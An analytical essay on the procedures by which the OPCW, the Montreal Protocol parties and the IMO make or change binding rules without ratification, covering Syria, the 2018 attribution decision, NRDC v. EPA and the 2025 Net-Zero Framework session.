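- The Council can stop a challenge inspection, an inspection that one member demands on another's territory.

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that is not satisfied with an explanation it asked for can request a special session of the Executive Council. Even there, the Council "may recommend" measures.

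The Convention is vague about who decides whether a state has broken it. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, infers from the voting rules that the Council can do so. In the Council's first 15 years, though, members rarely wanted to use their power to vote quickly. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) recounts that the Council worked essentially by consensus in that period and put off decisions when members could not agree.

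That caution suited at least one serious breach. The Convention set 29 April 2012 as the last possible date for destroying existing stockpiles, and Russia and the United States were going to miss it. After more than a year of negotiation, the Conference decided in December 2011 that they should continue under published timelines, with regular reports and visits by the Council. Members could have amended the deadline instead, but Trapp argues that this would have made the breach look normal. Both states were willing to finish the work, so the OPCW did not need to coerce them.

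### Inspections that go ahead unless the Council stops them

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. It sends the request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and preparations begin once the request meets the formal requirements. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention.

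The Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state facing it may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it, or if the Council fails to meet in time. A divided Council thus allows an inspection to proceed, whereas division in most international bodies prevents action because they need a majority to act.

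A separate rule gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its point of entry. The Council's discussions must not delay the process, so the notice period can run while the Council considers the request.

Inspectors do not get immediate access to the site when they arrive in the country. If the state accepts the boundary proposed in the request, that boundary becomes final within 24 hours of the team's arrival, under the inspection rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. If the state disputes it, negotiations can take up to three days, but the state must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. It may still protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the Convention. With the minimum notice, about five days can pass between the warning and the inspection. A state might be able to hide documents or small items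 in that time, though probably not a large production plant.

A challenge inspection is the Convention's fastest way to make a state act, because the state accepted the duty to admit inspectors when it joined. But by 2019 no member had ever requested one. Trapp thinks governments considered the political risk too high, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the mechanism. When reports of new chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the Director-General instead set up a fact-finding mission by agreement with the Syrian government. This let investigators start work without a confrontation, but they depended on Syria's cooperation and had no terms of reference negotiated among the members, which later made their findings easier to attack.

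### Two decisions on Syria in one day

Syria joined the Convention under threat of military strikes. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria deposited its instrument of accession the same day. The Convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October. Syria said it would apply the Convention provisionally until then, although the Convention has no clause on provisional application.

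On 27 September the Executive Council set a schedule for carrying out the American and Russian plan. Syria had a week to supply further details of its weapons, until 1 November to destroy its production equipment, and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate everything else. The Council could write that Syria "shall" do these things because Article IV empowers the Council to set the terms of destruction for a state that joins late.

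The decision also instructed the Secretariat to inspect any other site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. Trapp notes that this went well beyond the challenge procedure, because the Council kept no power to stop such an inspection. No member ever used this provision either.

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 later the same day and attached the OPCW decision to it. In the resolution, the Council finds that chemical weapons threaten international peace, reminds members of their duty under Article 25 of the UN Charter, and begins several paragraphs with "decides". It mentions Chapter VII only as the basis for measures it would impose if Syria failed to comply, so the wording does not quite support Trapp's description of the resolution as adopted under Chapter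 VII. The orders to Syria are still binding, since the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion does not require a reference to Chapter VII.

The OPCW decision set the dates and inspection rules, which the Security Council had neither the staff nor the expertise to write. Until 14 October, however, the decision's legal force under the Convention depended on Syria's promise to apply the treaty provisionally. Resolution 2118 removed that weakness by requiring Syria, as a UN member, to comply with every part of the decision.

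The resolution also let other countries help remove Syria's chemicals without breaching the Convention, which forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone. Syria's most dangerous chemicals had to leave the country for destruction, so the Security Council authorised states to acquire, transport and destroy them. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, that authorisation prevailed over the Convention. The OPCW could not have granted so clear an exemption by its own vote.

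Syria thus had a detailed and binding duty 13 days after the American and Russian agreement. A joint OPCW and UN mission eliminated the declared stockpile in about a year. The threat of further measures was weaker because the Security Council would have had to vote on them. In February 2017, several members proposed sanctions over chlorine attacks, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. There were also doubts about whether Syria had declared everything. The monthly reports that began in 2013 continued into 2026, and the 151st covers the period to 23 April of that year (OPCW, 2026).

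### The special session of June 2018

The fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to identify who had used them, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explained. From 2015 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN did so under a Security Council mandate. Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017, and the investigation ended. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain campaigned for the OPCW to take over the task.

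A member can request a special session of the Conference if a third of the members support it, and the session must open within 30 days unless the request specifies otherwise. Eleven states, including Britain, requested the fourth special session in a document dated 30 May 2018, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). The session opened 27 days later, on 26 June, with 152 states taking part.

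The Conference first approved the agenda by 98 votes to 9. Thirty other states supported Britain's draft decision. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to it, but none of the amendments won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi. The Conference then adopted the British text on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi withdrew its draft.

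The Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, so 71 of the 106 votes cast would have been enough. The other 46 participating states voted neither for nor against. If members cannot agree on a matter of substance, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours and try to bring about a consensus.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the Secretariat the new task of making arrangements to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria, in cases where the fact-finding mission had found use or likely use and the earlier joint investigation had not issued a report. Elsewhere, the Director-General could now provide experts to help identify those responsible if a member investigating a possible attack on its own territory asked for them. The Secretariat also had to preserve its information and share it with a UN body that was collecting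 evidence for criminal trials.

The decisions on attribution were legally binding, as Trapp says, but they mainly bound the OPCW's own staff. The Conference also demanded that Syria stop using chemical weapons and declare all those it had, which the Convention already required. The special session therefore took four weeks to produce a binding instruction to the Secretariat and hardly any new duties for states.

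Carrying out that instruction took longer. Only a regular session can adopt the OPCW's budget, so members could not fund the new team until November, when they approved the 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27. The team published its first report in April 2020, finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017.

### Was the 2018 decision an amendment in disguise?

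Russia, Syria and several other members argued that the Conference had no power to do this. They said the Convention makes the Secretariat a technical, fact-finding body and does not list naming the culprit among its functions. Cuba pointed out that Article VIII sends grave violations to the UN and concluded that the drafters meant the OPCW to be purely technical. India worried that the draft would upset the Convention's balance by giving the Secretariat new powers. Others thought the new task would intrude on the Security Council's role.

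If attribution was a new function, the members needed to amend the treaty. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members and no votes against. The 2018 decision would have failed both requirements as an amendment, because 24 members voted against it and its 82 supporters were well short of half the membership.

Defenders of the decision rely on the Conference's general powers. Article VIII allows the Conference to "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". It also requires the Conference to review compliance and promote the treaty's purpose. Under paragraph 37, the Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it, so the treaty did not need to list them all in advance. The Convention's inspection rules also require investigators of an alleged attack to report any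 information that might help identify where the weapons came from. The 2018 decision used very similar wording, requiring the Secretariat to report all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

The defenders seem to have the better argument. The Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons if it may not ask who used them. Cuba's argument from Article VIII is also weaker than it first appears, because the Council must send the UN its "relevant information and conclusions" in a grave case, which suggests that the OPCW may reach its own view before referring the matter. The decision did not give inspectors a new right of entry or make states declare anything new. The team can only gather facts for the Council and the Conference. According to UNIDIR, it cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state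 has broken the Convention.

Two points complicate the defenders' case. First, the team's task is to identify "perpetrators", who may be individuals or armed groups, while the Conference reviews the compliance of states. UNIDIR accepts that this overlap with criminal law needs further study. Second, under Article IX, a special session called over one state's unresolved doubts about another "may recommend" measures, and opponents could argue that a session largely about Syria had no wider power. However, the Conference probably kept its full power to decide, because the 2018 request relied on the general provisions of Article VIII and the agenda covered the global ban on chemical weapons.

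The vote could not count as an agreed interpretation of the Convention, since 24 parties opposed it, but it did not need to if Article VIII already gave the Conference the power. UNIDIR considers the decision valid unless a member challenges it through the Convention's dispute-settlement procedure, and no member appears to have done so. Russia and China instead tried to reopen the matter at the regular session in November 2018, where their draft lost by 82 votes to 30. Syria's government still refused to work with the new team.

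### Suspending a member's rights

*Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the OPCW's main sanction. If a state does not do what the Council has requested by the deadline, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges until it takes the necessary action. The Conference cannot expel a member. It can recommend, but not order, collective measures such as trade restrictions when prohibited activities could seriously damage the purpose of the Convention.

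The Council began this process against Syria on 9 July 2020, three months after the attribution team's first report. It gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done neither. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Newsday reported that the OPCW had never imposed such a sanction on a member.

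Syria's suspension came more than nine months after the Executive Council's request. The 90-day deadline for Syria to comply accounted for a good part of that time, and the Conference could have met sooner in a special session. Suspending Syria's rights did not require its consent, as with Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council. Syria remained bound by all its duties under the Convention.

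The sanction did not bring the government of Bashar al-Assad into compliance. Cooperation improved after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and in November 2025 the new government asked to have its rights restored without waiting for the next annual session. That month, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The decision apparently left the final step to the Executive Council, which can exercise functions the Conference delegates to it.

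According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar drafted the decision, and 66 other members sponsored it. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, according to DW. Two thirds of the Council could legally have decided the matter without consensus, so no single state could have kept the suspension in place, whereas one permanent member of the Security Council can keep open-ended UN sanctions in place.

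### Adding nerve agents to the annex

Members can change the Convention's annexes more easily than its main text if the change is administrative or technical. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends approval and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote. It normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of the approval. When everyone agrees, the process can therefore take about a year, and no parliament has to ratify the change. Changing the detailed rules for challenge inspections, however, requires a full amendment.

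An objection sends the proposal to the Conference, where two thirds of those voting can approve the change for every member. This makes the procedure much stronger than the amendment rule, under which a single state can block a change.

The Salisbury attack led to the first change in the Convention's lists of chemicals. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the lists did not include. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, and Russia later submitted its own. The Conference approved both sets of additions on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

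Using a Novichok to kill someone violated the Convention even before the agents were listed. The Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in amounts that fit that purpose. The ban can therefore cover a new weapon as soon as someone invents it, even though updating the lists takes longer. Listing the Novichoks brought them under the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

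Members could also have moved faster under the existing text. After an objection, the Conference must decide at its "next session", and Article XV does not say this must be a regular one. On that wording, a special session could take the decision within 30 days of a request. The Conference can also shorten the 180-day wait.

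## The Montreal Protocol: changing binding limits without ratification

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. Nearly every state has joined, and the parties normally meet once a year.

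The parties can change these limits by a decision called an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification, even one that voted against it. They adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment adopted in London in 1990 turned that cut into a ban from 2000, and another, adopted in Copenhagen in 1992, brought the ban forward to 1996.

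### From assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties base the adjustment on a scientific assessment. Article 6 requires one at least every four years, drawing on expert panels that cover the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
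3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
4. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties "forthwith".
5. The adjustment enters into force six months after the date of that notice, "unless otherwise provided in the decisions".

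The double majority prevents either group from imposing an adjustment on the other. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes. The developing countries could supply these alone, but the adjustment fails unless at least 21 developed countries also support it. The parties do not appear to have taken such a vote, because they have reached consensus each time. In practice, a determined minority can therefore delay an adjustment, although the others could legally outvote it.

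Unlike the whaling convention, the Protocol does not let a state exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time. A state that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the treaty, but withdrawal takes effect only a year after it gives notice. Adjustments usually enter into force after six months, so the new limit would bind that state until its withdrawal took effect.

### The shortest possible wait

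If both waiting periods run their normal length, an adjustment takes at least a year from the day the secretariat circulates the proposal, plus the length of the meeting and the time the depositary needs to send the notice. The parties can shorten only the second period, because the words "unless otherwise provided" apply only to entry into force. If they made an adjustment effective on the date of the notice, it could bind every party a little more than six months after circulation. This timeline assumes that the latest assessment already supports the change. If the danger is new, the panels may need months to study it before anyone can propose a limit.

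An extraordinary meeting can save some of this time, but the proposal must still circulate for six months. Under Article 11, the parties hold an extraordinary meeting if a regular meeting considers it necessary, or if a third of them support a state's request within six months. A state could collect that support while its proposal circulates. If the secretariat sent out a proposal in January, an extraordinary meeting could adopt it in July, four months before a regular meeting in November.

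The 1995 adjustments took longer than the minimum. The Vienna meeting opened on 5 December, so the secretariat had to circulate the proposals by 5 June. The parties adopted the adjustments on 7 December, but the depositary's notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), is dated 5 February 1996. Most of the adjustments entered into force on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption and fourteen months after the last permissible day for circulation. The protocol lets the parties set an earlier or later date, and they chose a later one, 1 January 1997, for a change to Annex E, which covers the pesticide methyl bromide.

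The process was only slightly faster in 2018. Parties meeting in Quito adopted adjustments on 9 November, and these entered into force for Canada about seven and a half months later, on 21 June 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019).

A limit may also require no cuts until years after it becomes law. The 1995 adjustments required developed countries to cut methyl bromide by a quarter from 2001 and end most uses by 2010. In 1997, the parties moved the first cut up to 1999 and the end date to 2005. These delays give manufacturers and farmers time to find substitutes, which suits a chemical that does its damage over decades. In an emergency, the parties would have to give up this lead time as well as shorten the legal waiting period.

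### Adjustments and amendments from the same meeting

Adjustments can change the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls, usually by tightening them, but they cannot add a new chemical. Adding one requires an amendment under Article 2(10), and amendments need ratification. Parties to an AI treaty with similar clauses could quickly lower an existing cap on the computing power used for training, but they would need an amendment to restrict a dangerous technique that the treaty did not cover.

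The parties have often adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, so their speed can be compared directly. In London in 1990, they tightened the limits on the original chemicals by adjustment and added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by amendment. In Copenhagen in 1992, they again tightened existing limits by adjustment and brought methyl bromide and two other groups of chemicals under control by amendment.

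*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), the depositary's notice after that year's meeting in Montreal, sets out different rules for the adjustments and the amendment. The adjustments would enter into force for all parties six months after the notice. The amendment would enter into force on 1 January 1999 at the earliest, and only if twenty parties had ratified it. It would then bind each additional party 90 days after that party ratified it.

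| Meeting | Date of adoption | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | Parties that had ratified the amendment by March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 | 171 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 | 159 |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 10 November 1999 | 113 |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 25 February 2002 | 66 |

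The adjustments took effect eight to ten months after adoption, and the amendments nineteen to twenty-seven months after. The larger difference is in how many states each bound. The ratification figures come from *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows environmental talks. The Protocol had 186 parties at the time, and nearly two thirds of them had still not ratified the Beijing amendment more than four years after the meeting that adopted it.

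These gaps also weaken later adjustments. An adjustment can tighten only a limit that a state already has, so a state outside the Copenhagen Amendment presumably had no duty to follow the methyl bromide schedules of 1995 and 1997. The parties put pressure on such states through a 1997 amendment that banned trade in methyl bromide with them.

The most recent amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry adopted them as substitutes for CFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol did not list HFCs, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment. The parties held an extraordinary meeting on HFCs in Vienna in July 2016 and adopted the amendment at their regular meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, more than 26 months later.

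Slow ratification only partly explains that delay, because twenty parties had ratified by November 2017 but the Kigali text ruled out entry into force before 2019. Large producers joined later still. China accepted the amendment in 2021, and the United States ratified it in 2022, six years after its adoption. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the Protocol's secretariat, the parties adopted a decision on the status of Kigali ratifications as late as their thirty-seventh meeting, in 2025.

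Once a state has joined, however, the parties can tighten its HFC limits without a new ratification. The Kigali Amendment also extended the adjustment power to the figures for each gas's warming effect, which determine how much each gas counts towards a country's limit (UK government, 2024). The parties thus had to ratify once to bring HFCs under the faster procedure.

### The extraordinary meeting of March 2004

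Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 1 January 2005. Farmers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before they plant crops such as strawberries, and for some uses they had no good substitute. Article 2H(5) therefore exempts whatever amount the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agree are critical. The article does not require the parties to circulate a proposal six months in advance, or to wait after the decision before it takes effect.

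The parties could not agree on the first exemptions at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003. The United States wanted exemptions lasting several years, while the European Community wanted to review them every year and reduce the amounts each time. The parties decided to hold an extraordinary meeting, the first under the Protocol, from 24 to 26 March 2004. In the same decision, which UNEP reproduces, they set the provisional agenda and allocated money for the meeting. Convening the meeting took more than four months, and delegates used some of that time for informal talks in Buenos Aires and Montreal.

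The meeting reached agreement late on its third day. It approved 13,256 tonnes of critical uses by eleven countries for 2005 only, with about two thirds going to the United States. The compromise used a double cap, with one limit on total use and a lower one on new production. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the lower limit as 30 per cent of 1991 levels. A country whose approved uses exceeded its production limit had to cover the difference from existing stocks.

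The approaching ban probably helped the parties agree. If the meeting had failed, the ban would have applied without exemptions from January, so delay mainly hurt the states that wanted more methyl bromide. Those states still had some leverage, since rumours circulated that the United States might leave the Protocol if it did not get its exemptions.

The agenda also included an adjustment proposed by the European Community. Developing countries had until 2015 to end most uses of methyl bromide, and the Community wanted them to accept further cuts before then. Several refused to discuss new limits while richer countries were obtaining large exemptions. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) records that the parties agreed only to consider such cuts "preferably by 2006". If the proposal had met the six-month circulation rule, the meeting could legally have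 adopted it, but there was no political agreement to do so.

Guatemala and a group of eight African countries also submitted three draft decisions on phasing out methyl bromide and finding alternatives to it. One delegation objected that these were not on the agenda, so the meeting sent them to a working group due to meet in July instead of deciding on them. An extraordinary session can finish in three days partly because its narrow agenda excludes other business.

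The meeting could relax an approaching ban in three days, but it could not have imposed a new limit nearly as fast. Countries still had to put its decision into national law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rule on exemptions in December 2004, nine months after the meeting and days before the ban began.

### NRDC v. EPA: a decision that American courts would not enforce

The EPA's rule allowed American companies to produce or import 7,659 tonnes of methyl bromide, the full amount the parties had permitted. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that this was too much. In the March decision, the parties had said that each country with an exemption "should ensure" that its procedures took existing stocks into account. They had also cited conditions from 1997, under which a country should permit new production only if stocks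 were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

The EPA had not reduced new production to account for the whole American stockpile, whose size it declined to disclose. The record suggested that the stockpile was at least as large as the country's total exemption for 2005. The EPA also let users without an exemption draw on it. The agency replied that it had respected the agreed tonnages and that the remaining conditions were only exhortations.

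The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* in August 2006. Judge Randolph wrote for the court that later decisions by the Protocol's parties "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". The Act implements the Protocol in the United States and allows methyl bromide exemptions only to the extent that they are consistent with the Protocol. NRDC therefore had no domestic legal rule to enforce, even if the EPA had departed from the decisions.

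The court's main concern was constitutional. If a meeting of 189 countries could make rules that American judges had to enforce, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. The court instead read the Protocol and the statute as creating a continuing political commitment, which let it avoid deciding whether the Constitution forbids either arrangement.

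Randolph supported this reading with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law. He called Article 2H(5) an "agreement to agree", which courts usually do not enforce in contract law either.

The EPA had described the decisions as later agreements on the interpretation of the treaty. The court answered that an interpretation can only clarify existing words, and Article 2H(5) contained nothing on stocks or feasible reductions. The court also relied on the fact that when the parties met again in 2005 to settle the exemptions for 2006, they did not criticise the American rule or begin the Protocol's non-compliance procedure.

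### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling does not apply to adjustments. When Congress implemented the Protocol in American law, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. The court's concern about delegation could in principle extend to adjustments, since Congress accepted them before anyone knew their content. The court did not have to consider this because nobody had challenged an adjustment.

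Congress had itself limited the domestic effect of future adjustments to the methyl bromide schedule. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year and not to set a stricter one. If the parties had later agreed on a faster phase-out, it would have bound the United States under international law, but the EPA would have lacked clear authority to impose it on companies. An adjustment can therefore take legal effect, the third stage, without ratification and still need a new statute at the fourth.

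Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He stressed that the case did not settle whether American courts must follow an international court whose jurisdiction the United States has accepted. In 2008, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts without legislation. That decision is consistent with the result in the methyl bromide case, though it concerned a court judgment rather than a vote by treaty parties.

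The 2006 ruling also left open what would happen if the EPA exceeded the tonnages. The EPA had stayed within the parties' figures, and the dispute was about the conditions attached to them. NRDC challenged the EPA again over the exemptions for 2007. According to Judge Williams's summary, NRDC now argued that the agency had read the Clean Air Act unreasonably and acted arbitrarily in light of American agreements with other nations. On that argument, an international decision that is not itself law could still help to show that an agency acted unreasonably.

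### What critics reply

Much of the early debate was about the Constitution, and *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discussed the ruling in constitutional terms. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, instead asked whether the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. Other critics argue that the methyl bromide decisions bind the United States under international law even if no American court can enforce them.

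The text of the Protocol supports these critics. The United States accepted a complete ban, except for the amount that the parties "decide to permit". Anything beyond that amount breaches the ban itself, which is binding. The International Court of Justice strengthened this argument in its 2025 climate opinion by recognising that conference decisions can create obligations where a treaty provides for them. On this view, Randolph was right that domestic courts need not enforce the decision, but wrong to treat it as merely political.

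The comparison to an agreed speed limit also has a problem. The parties to the Protocol were granting relief from a ban that the United States had already accepted and written into its own law, whereas the officials in Randolph's example impose a new burden on drivers. The EPA needed the parties' permission because the Clean Air Act allowed no exemption inconsistent with the Protocol. It is hard to see why that permission should count in American law if the conditions attached to it do not.

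The court's defenders can answer that the parties wrote "should" in the disputed paragraph, although they used "shall" elsewhere in the same decision. This wording makes the EPA's reading of the stock conditions plausible, but it does not support the court's broader claim about decisions of this kind, because that claim would apply equally to a paragraph with mandatory wording.

Negotiators can reduce this risk by stating in the treaty which later decisions will bind and on what subjects, and by asking each government to pass a law in advance that gives those decisions domestic effect. In 1990, Congress passed such a law for adjustments. Some countries may have difficulty passing one for the constitutional reasons that troubled the American court, but they can address those before an emergency.

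## The International Maritime Organization: tacit acceptance and the adjourned session of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can also change binding rules without waiting for governments to ratify them. It does this by tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. In October 2025 an extraordinary session of an IMO committee could have used this procedure to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, but a majority voted to adjourn for a year. By early December 2026 the session had still not resumed.

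### How silence becomes consent

IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships dates from 1973 and is usually called MARPOL. Its articles contain the general duties, and its six annexes contain the technical rules, with air pollution in Annex VI. The Marine Environment Protection Committee handles changes to the annexes. Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973) sets out the usual steps:

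1. The Secretary-General circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object. Objections from a third of them, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, stop the amendment for everyone.
4. If neither threshold is reached, the amendment enters into force six months later.

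The shortest possible wait after adoption is therefore sixteen months, or twenty-two months counting from circulation. The committee may allow more time for objections but not less, and in practice it stays close to the minimum. The committee adopted rules on reporting fuel use in October 2016, and its resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date of acceptance. The rules entered into force the following March.

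A single party can also opt out of an amendment by declaring, before it enters into force, that it does not accept it or must first expressly approve it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out of an adjustment in this way. Under MARPOL, however, a state that opts out is treated as a non-party for that amendment, and Article 5 requires other parties to give non-parties' ships no more favourable treatment than their own. A ship from that state could therefore still be held to the new rule in foreign ports, where officials have the right to inspect it.

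Article 16 also allows amendments through a special conference, which IMO must convene if a third of the parties support a request for one. The paragraph on conferences does not mention the six-month circulation, and it applies the usual acceptance timetable "unless the Conference decides otherwise". This wording might let a conference act faster than the committee, though governments would probably resist losing time to object.

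### Why shipping moved away from explicit acceptance

Under older shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Each new party raised the number of acceptances needed, and many governments that had no objection never sent one. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none entered into force. In 1974, governments replaced the convention with one that included tacit acceptance.

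Annex VI shows how much the choice between explicit and tacit acceptance can matter. States added the annex to MARPOL through a 1997 protocol that needed ratification by fifteen states with half of the world's tonnage. That took until May 2004, and the annex entered into force a year later. IMO now counts 108 parties to it, while Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO’s Net-Zero Framework* (2026) gives 111. With 108 parties, an amendment that required explicit acceptance would need 72 of them, again with half the tonnage, and a government that did nothing would count against it. Under tacit acceptance, silence would count as acceptance, and opponents would need 36 objections to block the amendment.

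The tonnage rule gives a few states much more weight than the rest. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly two fifths of the world's fleet, so they could come close to blocking an amendment by themselves.

Tacit acceptance is faster than ratification but slow for an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used it to introduce security rules for ships and ports. A conference adopted the rules in December 2002, and they entered into force on 1 July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. The Security Council imposed its rules on terrorist financing within seventeen days of the attacks.

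### A session called to adopt one measure

The Net-Zero Framework would require ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage to reduce the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy, under limits that tighten every year. Ships that exceed the limits would have to obtain credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund that rewards low-emission shipping and supports developing countries.

The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, after Saudi Arabia asked for a vote, according to *IMO MEPC 83 readout* (2025), a summary by researchers at University College London. The researchers expected a simple yes-or-no decision in October, with a favourable result. However, the April approval needed only a simple majority. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, notes in its *MEPC 83 meeting summary* that the approval was not a formal decision under Article 16.

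IMO scheduled the extraordinary session for 14 to 17 October, just after the six-month circulation period ended. The next regular session was the following April, so the extra meeting could have saved about half a year. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 2nd extraordinary session (MEPC/ES.2)* (2025) listed the framework for consideration "with a view to adoption". If the committee had adopted it then, the framework would have entered into force on 1 March 2027 unless enough parties objected.

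### The dispute over tacit acceptance

At the session, some states proposed that the framework enter into force only by explicit acceptance. BIMCO (2025), an international association of shipowners, reported that many members supported the idea, while others insisted on IMO's usual practice of tacit acceptance. Under Article 16, tacit acceptance is the default for an annex, but the committee can choose explicit acceptance when it adopts the amendment.

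Requiring explicit acceptance would have changed the measure itself, because the draft contained fixed dates that began as soon as the sixteen months were over. BIMCO explained that the framework would then have entered into force much later, if at all. States could have voted for it in London and then blocked it by never sending their acceptances.

There is a reasonable case for explicit acceptance here. Governments designed the tacit procedure for technical rules that would otherwise go out of date, whereas a charge on emissions raises money, which in many countries is a matter for parliament. Supporters of the framework could answer that the parties agreed to Article 16 when they joined, and that any government with a constitutional difficulty could declare that its express approval was needed. Such a declaration would prevent the government from being bound by silence, but its ships would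 still face the charge in other countries' ports, which may be why opponents wanted to change the procedure for everyone.

The dispute also shows a drawback of fast acceptance procedures. When a treaty needs ratification, a doubtful government can vote for the text and decide later whether to join. Under tacit acceptance, the vote at the session is close to the final decision, so opponents have more reason to fight the text there. This can delay adoption and offset some of the time the procedure saves afterward.

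The United States meanwhile led a group of states that wanted to delay adoption, and it threatened to retaliate against countries that backed the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). A week before the final vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation said possible measures included extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on officials. For a country that depends on trade with the United States, the harm from such measures could easily outweigh the benefits of a shipping rule.

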